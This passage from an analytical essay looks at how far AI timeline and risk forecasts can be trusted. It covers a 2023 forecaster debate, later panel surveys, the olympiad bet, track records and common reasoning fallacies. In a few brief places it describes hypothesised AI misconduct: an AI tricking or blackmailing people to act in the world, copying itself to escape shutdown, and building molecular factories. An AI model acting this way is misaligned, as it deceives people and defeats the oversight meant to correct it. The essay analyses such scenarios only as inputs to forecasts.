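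All these results depend on people predicting their own changes of mind, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they can. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to affect their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers were paying attention. The group's median forecast for a world where the deadly incidents happened was 37% when it spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when it spent about an hour on a version of the same question. The 5% figure could easily be far off, though it would have to be many times too low for the crux to close most of the gap.

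### Powerful AI by 2100, but power over the world in 2450

The longer-run forecasts are more informative about timelines. Both groups thought it very likely that "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would arrive this century. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

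Two people could both give a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 while expecting it 50 years apart, one in 2035 and the other in 2085. But even if the sceptics expected powerful AI as late as the 2090s, they would still be leaving about 350 years before AI is in charge, which is far longer than any plausible disagreement over when powerful AI arrives.

The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. An AI that handled 95% of cognitive work might still need people for many rare but important tasks, as self-driving cars have. Robots, on which power in the physical world partly depends, might lag far behind software. AI might also run short of useful training data. And people might choose not to deploy it widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave that outcome a 20% chance in 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%. The concerned group thought human-level AI would quickly speed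 up research on its successors and could act in the world through computers and the people it hired, tricked or blackmailed.

Their forecasts for the economy were just as far apart. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The lowest forecast among the concerned, 15%, was above the highest among the sceptics, 11.2%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people had powerful AI under control, while others thought it would show how dangerous AI had become.

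The groups' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

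(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.) The sceptics were also concerned about AI, and several said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous was about when it would become dangerous, although the groups still differed greatly over extinction.

### Which outcome needs a long chain of events?

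The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason. According to one concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for it to survive.

The choice matters enormously. Suppose there are five steps and each has a 50% chance. The product is

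0.5⁵ = 0.03, or 3%.

The risk of extinction is 3% if all five steps have to happen for extinction, but 97% if all five have to happen for survival. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which they surely aren't, since a world that handles one danger well is more likely to handle the next one well. The two sides would have to agree on which outcome happens by default before better estimates for the individual steps could resolve their disagreement.

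Sceptics and concerned participants had different starting points. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humans would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent.

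### The same question nine months later

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, offers a comparison, because it asked the same people the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

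| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025, the superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely outcome was a "technology of the decade", which 38% chose. By 2026, it was a "technology of the century", which 43% chose. The distance between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months. The distance between experts and the public grew.

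Experts might change their forecasts in response to events but not debates. The 2023 study also fits this idea, since the most common reason the concerned participants gave for changing their forecasts was the news. Superforecasters are also supposed to be good at updating on new evidence, and a great deal of it about AI emerged between the two surveys.

But the comparison can't establish this. The two studies asked different people different questions, and there is no sensible way to compare 0.39 levels of impact with five percentage points of risk. LEAP's panelists also had nine months to change their answers, compared with two for the debaters. The panelists must have encountered plenty of arguments about AI in that time, so they weren't responding only to events. Individual answers were also unstable. About 15% of the experts and superforecasters moved up by more than one level, while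 11% moved down by more than one, presumably after seeing much the same news.

A proper test would randomly assign half of a large group of forecasters to debate their opponents, leave the other half to follow the news, and compare how much each half's forecasts changed. The 2023 study had no such comparison group. Even with one, a modest effect of debate would have been hard to detect because there were only 11 people on each side.

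### Why so little movement?

Experts in other fields can also fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory held and when the other's did.

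Some of the forecasters may just have been stubborn. One commenter on the Forum thought the concerned group had more reason to be, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% and not 0.1%. He also argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception. That is a reasonable worry, though those records come from questions that mostly closed within a year or so. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and escape shutdown. If they mean it, they aren't simply refusing to change their minds, but the promise is easy to make because they think there is only a 1% chance of such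 a finding.

A second reading is that the groups trust different kinds of argument. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Another commenter asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. A third suggested that the difference has little to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, usually in several steps, while anyone who expects no break can point to the record. If so, the preference for long arguments is partly a result of the forecast and can't fully explain it. The same could be said of Yudkowsky and Hanson.

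The third reading is that the groups started with different priors. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and someone at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. Suppose they see the same evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first person's odds become 10 to 3, or 77%, and the second person's become 10 to 999, or 1%. Both have updated correctly, yet they are now 76 points apart instead of 25. The sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25%, and eight weeks of reading other people's comments is unlikely to provide it. Aumann's theorem doesn't imply that they should agree, because it applies only to people with identical priors, an assumption that *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic.

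Different priors could justify almost any disagreement, though, and citing them doesn't explain where they came from. The 2023 participants formed theirs over years of reading, work and conversation with people who mostly agreed with them. If a prior partly reflects what someone's friends believe, they should hold it less firmly than one based on evidence.

These explanations overlap, and the study wasn't designed to separate them. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the same people differ over multi-step arguments on other subjects, and whether those who trust such arguments forecast better or worse. Most of the cruxes will have answers by the end of 2030. The participants wrote down in 2023 how much each answer should change their forecasts, so researchers can then check whose forecasts actually change.

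## Do track records show whom to believe?

Debate did little to bring forecasters together, and their track records are only a limited guide to whom to believe. Most records cover a few years and questions other than the ones in dispute. The best-known successes and failures often became known because someone went looking for them, so they may not be representative.

### The tournament's first answers

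By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

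Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. This gives some support to forecasts that start from a trend, as Kokotajlo's does, though continuing a trend can't predict when it will break.

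The two groups were further apart on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Likelihood ratio (specialists ÷ superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
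| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so anyone who expected it would have done well on every question. The four results are therefore much weaker evidence for trusting the specialists than four independent successes would be. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which overstates that evidence because it treats the questions as independent.

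The specialists' optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from specialists and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, but in both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and this happened to lead to smaller errors in AI.

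The institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with views on long-term risk, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader can't choose between the worried and the unworried by their scores on the 38 questions. This doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right, or that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. The participants were so similar in skill that luck probably explains much of the difference in their scores, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Even a clear correlation wouldn't have settled the matter, since someone good at predicting the price of hydrogen two years ahead may have no special insight into 2100.

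One question that closes in 2030 is more closely related to the dispute over dates: whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the specialists' favour. If he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, at about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

### A year's forecast, nearly met in three weeks

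LEAP has provided a quicker check. When its spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how long the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 91% of the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

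Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months. This is close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than its trend since 2024. The panelists' answers match an extrapolation of the longer trend, though they may not have reasoned that way. So the advice to trust trends over people is incomplete, because someone still has to choose which trend to use. One more doubling by December would take the record above six hours and leave all three medians far too low. That result would hardly help anyone choose between experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts were six minutes apart.

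### What one gold medal is worth

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six olympiad problems, just enough for gold. The specialists had given this 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had.

Suppose a reader began by thinking it equally likely that either group's forecasts were the better guide. Multiplying even odds by 3.7 gives a 79% chance that the specialists' were. But this calculation only compares two sets of numbers for one contest. The reader wants to know whether specialists are better judges of AI in general, and one contest says much less about that. If they are better judges, they might come out ahead on 65% of AI questions, compared with 50% if they aren't. Their success here then has a likelihood ratio of

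0.65 ÷ 0.50 = 1.3,

which raises the probability that they are better judges from 50% to 57%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had staked their reputations on the same event. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. An AI built before the contest had to win gold under exam time limits in one of the years 2022 to 2025. No money was involved. The winner would get "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the likelihood ratio. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated the higher forecast as exactly 16%:

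- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, or one bit for Yudkowsky.
- If none did, it would be 0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained what would make him concede the bet on the page of a prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and submit one proof per problem, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the questions. OpenAI's account of its result seems to fit these terms. Willison (2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former medallists gave it 35 points out of 42. A comment under Christiano's original post reports that he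 confirmed the outcome and that the market resolved to yes.

Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, or at least had not claimed that the chance was above 16%. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and in 2025 neither company's model solved it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for that outcome.

The 2025 problems also happened to suit AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Five of the six problems scored 25 or less on his scale, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth scored 50. AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the five, so the medal showed better reliability more than any new ability. If a hard problem had replaced one of the five easier ones, the same models might have won silver, and Christiano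 would have gained his eighth of a bit.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Those changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2, which are fairly large for an event that, by his own account, mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had also initially suggested that observers who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. A reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question and that a 5% increase would be more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed.

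Expertise did not guarantee a good forecast either. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei recalls that in 2021 he predicted a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025, he announced the gold medal.

### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was telling readers that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought many people were frightened mainly because the claim came from Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than anyone else's who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Those estimates were about risk, but the post's two clearest examples of error are timeline forecasts that failed.

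In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team was also designing a programming language called Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

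Garfinkel considered his next three examples more open to dispute:

- In 2008 Yudkowsky was confident that a small team with little computing power could set off an extremely sudden takeoff.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on mathematical results about rational choice that, according to some critics, reveal little about how AI systems will behave.

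The last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely look better. He also estimated a roughly 50% chance that he would need to correct something. After a long discussion, he conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main conclusion about deference, and said he might drop the example about rational choice.

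Critics stressed that Garfinkel had selected Yudkowsky's errors. One claimed he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in the effective altruism movement. He may well be right, because a list of errors doesn't show how many predictions someone made. Six bad predictions would be an impressive record in this field if someone had made sixty, but a dreadful one if they had made seven. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes, so readers had already seen a selection that favoured him.

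The same critic thought it unfair to use predictions Yudkowsky made at about twenty, and pointed out that he had long since disowned everything he wrote up to 2001. Yudkowsky had also described the forecast about his own team as only a guess, and it extended to 2020. Garfinkel replied that the nanotechnology forecast was no passing teenage opinion. Yudkowsky had helped to found an organisation partly because of it, and it closely resembled his later forecast about AI. That makes the example relevant, but it is still weak evidence about someone's judgement more than twenty years later. Without the two early examples, the case rests mostly on claims that informed people still dispute, though the one about computing power now looks less plausible than it once did.

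Others replied that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had identified an important problem before nearly anyone else, and few of his critics had ever made a claim bold enough to look badly wrong later. On this view, people who do original work will have mixed records, and deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but thought the quality of his probabilities was a separate question. He added that most people in his community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

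Originality and calibration (giving probabilities that match how often things happen) are different merits, so Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him on takeoff but a poor reason to adopt his numbers. One commenter suggested correcting for his overconfidence, for example by reading 90% as 45%, and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. This would work if anyone knew how large the correction should be, but that can't be estimated from six examples chosen for being wrong. His timelines are even harder to score because he now avoids naming years.

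### The same treatment for others

A critic could easily write such a post about Hanson. Garfinkel mentions Hanson's praise for Cyc in a footnote, and the critic could add that Hanson expected brain emulation before hand-coded AI and that in 2016 he wrote a post titled *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He was in his late forties by the 2008 debate, so youth would not explain these views. But his defenders could answer as Yudkowsky's did. Hanson was among the first to propose betting markets to settle scientific questions, and his expectation that rivals would stay close to the leading AI project has held up well so far.

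Kokotajlo's reputation owes much to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay that described each of the following five years. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted widespread chatbots, models that reason step by step and American limits on chip exports. He also expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate territories, which has happened much less than the essay suggested.

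*AI 2027* has allowed a more systematic check. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. On the quantities it could measure, progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that the story places 32 months after its publication in April 2025 would take

32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months,

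and the end of 2027 would become the spring of 2029. That is a modest miss for such a detailed forecast, and the forecasters deserve credit for publishing it. But they were marking their own work, and 2025 was the easy part. The story's dramatic claims depend on AI speeding up AI research in 2027, and a good or bad score for 2025 says little about them.

Gary Marcus's record depends heavily on which predictions you count. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Two years later he predicted that 2024 would bring several models about as good as GPT-4 but no huge advance on it, along with a price war and no solution to hallucinations. That prediction was fairly accurate, although OpenAI released its first reasoning model that autumn. He has also bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI won't be able to do eight of ten demanding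 tasks by the end of 2027. The bet should be more informative than the essay, because "hitting a wall" could describe almost any disappointment.

Sceptics also have an advantage similar to that of the no-change rule in the tournament. Anyone who says every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right until the year it does. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 1%. A year without AGI favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and ten such years favour the second by only about 1.5. A decade of correct annual predictions would therefore barely help a reader choose between an early date and a late one.

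### Right by luck

One commenter under Christiano's post put the chance of an olympiad gold at 30%, nearly twice Yudkowsky's figure. When someone asked why, the commenter said it was "just an intuition" that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By the measure used for the bet, this forecast beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's.

If enough people make bold forecasts, some will be right whatever their methods. Suppose 200 people each make one. Four have real insight and a 50% chance of being right, while the other 196 have a 5% chance. On average, two of the insightful forecasters and about ten of the others will succeed. After a surprise, most people look only at the forecasters who were right. All of those forecasters will have an explanation of how they knew, but only about one in six will have real insight.

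A second success is much more informative. If all twelve make another bold forecast on an unrelated question, we should expect an average of about one insightful forecaster and 0.5 lucky ones to be right again. The chance that someone who was right both times has insight therefore rises to about two thirds.

Forecasts about AI are usually related, though. Someone who always expects rapid progress will be right repeatedly while progress is rapid, just as a permanent sceptic would be during a slump. Kokotajlo's successes since 2021 are more impressive because many were specific, but most were still predictions of rapid progress. A track record would be stronger evidence if the forecaster had correctly predicted where AI would disappoint as well as where it would surprise people, and had written down the probabilities beforehand.

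## How can an outsider tell a well-supported minority forecast from a merely persuasive one?

Track records are a limited guide, so an outsider also has to judge the forecast itself, usually without enough technical knowledge to check each premise. Many people who try this find one side convincing until they read the other side's case.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient history. Alexander believed him, then read the critics and thought them obviously right, then read a reply to the critics and wavered again. He decided that he knew too little about ancient history to learn anything from how good an argument sounded.

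A friend in business complained to Alexander about job applicants who lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, because they could follow valid reasoning and still reject its conclusion. Alexander thinks this refusal protects most people, because a skilled arguer could otherwise talk them into almost anything. If false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who finds an argument convincing should keep their old opinion.

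One objection is that someone who ignores all clever arguments also ignores the correct ones. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, partly because he couldn't explain what moved them, until measurements of magnetism in the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. An outsider who dismissed Wegener as merely clever would have been wrong throughout. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and makes an exception only for notoriously misleading arguments in fields he doesn't know.

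The case for ignoring arguments also depends on the ratio being exactly 1, which seems unlikely. If a reader would be convinced by the arguments for 90% of true minority views and 60% of false ones, the ratio is 1.5, and being convinced should raise the reader's confidence in a view from 10% to about 14%. That is a small change, and the reader could learn more by checking for the things that make weak arguments persuasive.

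### A detailed story

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations.

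The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since relations are suspended in both cases. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. They made the same mistake about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving it 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

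Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who read the short version gave too low a figure because they hadn't thought of Poland, in which case the longer version helped. Tversky and Kahneman suggest instead that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the two events together.

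If the first explanation is right, a detailed AI scenario can correct a forecast that was too low because the reader hadn't imagined how the event might happen. If the second is right, the scenario makes the particular events it describes seem more likely than they are. A reader can allow for both by first asking how likely the outcome is by any route, and then how often it would happen the way the scenario describes.

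Counting cases makes this easier. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made that mistake. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stronger claim that frequencies can make many such biases disappear. For AGI, a reader could imagine 100 futures consistent with what we know today, count those in which it arrives by 2030, and then count how many of those follow the story. Because the futures are imaginary, this can make the reader's estimates consistent but not accurate.

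*AI 2027* is a detailed story of this kind. The exact course of events it describes is far less likely than superintelligence by the end of 2027, which could come about in many other ways. The detail let its writers grade it later, but finding the story gripping is not a reason to believe the date. The same applies to a detailed account of how hospitals, insurers and regulators might hold AI back until the 2060s.

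Yudkowsky's post *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which forecasters rated a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more likely when it was paired with a Soviet invasion of Poland. He uses it to make readers suspicious of futurists who add a lot of detail to their predictions. One could be equally suspicious of his own scenario, in which an AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and builds molecular factories. His best answer is that this is only one of many things a superintelligence might do, so the danger doesn't depend on it.

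### Long chains and alternative routes

If a forecast needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33%.

A reader who agrees with every step of an argument may be surprised that its conclusion can be more likely false than true. If the conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 11%.

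Yudkowsky thinks people misuse this calculation so often that they should avoid it. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his example, a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

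Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was still picturing the Trump of August 2015 when he judged the later stages. A candidate who has already won several contests is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances in the next one should be higher. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that it is hard to adjust far enough for a success one has only imagined. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage. And people tend to give middling probabilities to anything they are asked about, so a sceptic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

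A simple example shows how much the first problem matters. Suppose AGI by 2040 needs five advances, and they are either all fairly easy or all fairly hard, with equal probability. If they are easy, each has a 98% chance. If they are hard, each has a 62% chance. Any one advance, considered alone, has an 80% chance, but the chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.98⁵ + 0.5 × 0.62⁵ = 0.50, or 50%.

Multiplying the five 80% figures would give 33%. The difference arises because each success makes the "easy" case more likely, so after four successes the fifth advance has a 93% chance of success.

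Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is correct if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky, who says he has never reasoned in stages, therefore goes too far in advising others not to. Intuition isn't a safe replacement, because people who judge by imagining scenarios tend to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, according to Tversky and Kahneman. A reader who follows a long argument without writing down any numbers may therefore trust it too much. A sceptic may also trust it too little after multiplying too many cautious estimates.

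An outcome with several independent routes can be likely even if each route is not. If five routes to AGI by 2040 each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that this can mislead in the opposite direction, since anyone who wants a high probability can keep adding routes. The routes may also depend on the same condition. Suppose all five need computing to keep getting cheaper at its past rate, which has a 25% chance, and each then has an 80% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 25%.

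| | Unrelated | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five necessary steps, each 80% likely | 33% | 50% |
| Five alternative routes, each 20% likely | 67% | 25% |

The outsider should therefore ask which steps are really necessary, and what could make several of them succeed or fail together. A forecaster who estimates the chance of AGI by 2040 from a chain of steps should also separately estimate the chance of no AGI by then, which requires every route to fail. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so if each calculation gives 3%, at least one of the chains must be wrong. This check would have been useful in the 2023 debate on AI risk, where the two sides built their chains towards opposite outcomes.

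### Ten forecasters, or one?

An unusual forecast seems more credible when ten people hold it, but if they all relied on the same report, they will all be wrong if the report is. A standard formula, used by Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gives the number of independent estimates that a group is worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

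Here N is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same one. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8, the answer is

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1.2.

Adding more people hardly helps:

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
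| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.8 would be high for people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and an average of 0.77 for three language models that answered 568 forecasting questions. Nobody can yet calculate the figure for AGI dates, because that would require knowing the forecasters' errors. It may well be higher than usual, since people who forecast AGI tend to read the same few reports and use the same METR chart.

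Discussion can make the problem worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more alike when they see each other's, and that the group can become less accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found an extreme case in language models estimating unknown quantities. Three rounds of debate between copies of the same model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. The effect on people is probably smaller, because they bring more varied knowledge to a debate than copies of one model do.

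Forecasters can agree because the evidence is good and they have all understood it, so an outsider needs to know how each of them reached their view. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advises people to ask this whenever someone gives them a date, and to say whose view they are relying on when they give one themselves. An outsider can also ask what the forecaster would believe if a particular source turned out to be wrong. If eight of ten forecasters would abandon an early date without METR's trend, those eight should count as little more than one. The same applies to ten economists who all reason from the slow spread of electric motors.

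### Who joins the field

Experts may agree with an argument because it brought them into the field. Suppose 1,000 people hear a case for early AGI and 100 find it convincing. Thirty of those 100 take jobs in the field, but only nine of the other 900 do. In a survey of the field, 30 of 39 people, or 77%, would accept the argument, even though it convinced only 10% of those who heard it.

A well-known example comes from a 2009 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. About 73% of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists may know better arguments. It seems more likely that religious people are keener to study religion, although the survey alone can't show this.

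Selection can also affect forecasts of late AGI. If most people in a university department consider talk of AGI unserious, researchers who take it seriously may go elsewhere, and agreement within the department will partly reflect who chose to work there. AI Impacts reduces this problem in its surveys by inviting researchers who have published at major conferences, whatever they think of AGI, though those who reply may still be unusually interested in it.

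The best test would be to find people who studied the argument for some other reason and see what they concluded. The sceptics in the 2023 study come fairly close, since they read the case for concern as part of it. But the researchers had chosen them for their low forecasts, so they weren't a random sample. People who move away from the view they were selected for, such as a safety researcher who comes to expect a late date, are more informative. Even then, it matters how many others moved the opposite way.

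### Interest and comfort

Company heads have a reason to predict AGI soon, because investors will pay more for a share of a company that might build it. Campaigners also benefit from predicting an early date, since people are more likely to donate or protest over something due in three years than in forty. A well-known sceptic has an audience that expects scepticism, and an academic whose methods have gone out of fashion may welcome claims that the fashionable ones are failing.

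Some of the pressure on forecasters is emotional rather than financial. A late forecast is comfortable for anyone who would rather not rethink a career or worry about their children. An early one can flatter people who work on AI by making their work seem important.

A comment in *casebash's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that optimists easily find financial opportunities that depend on them staying optimistic. Even honest people could then drift towards the views that earn them money. A grant that depends on its recipient staying worried could have the same effect.

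These motives can make a forecast less informative without making it wrong. Suppose a company head who privately expected AGI within five years would say so 90% of the time, and one who didn't expect it would still claim to 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a listener who began at 50% should become only about 55% confident that the speaker believes the forecast, and the speaker might still be mistaken.

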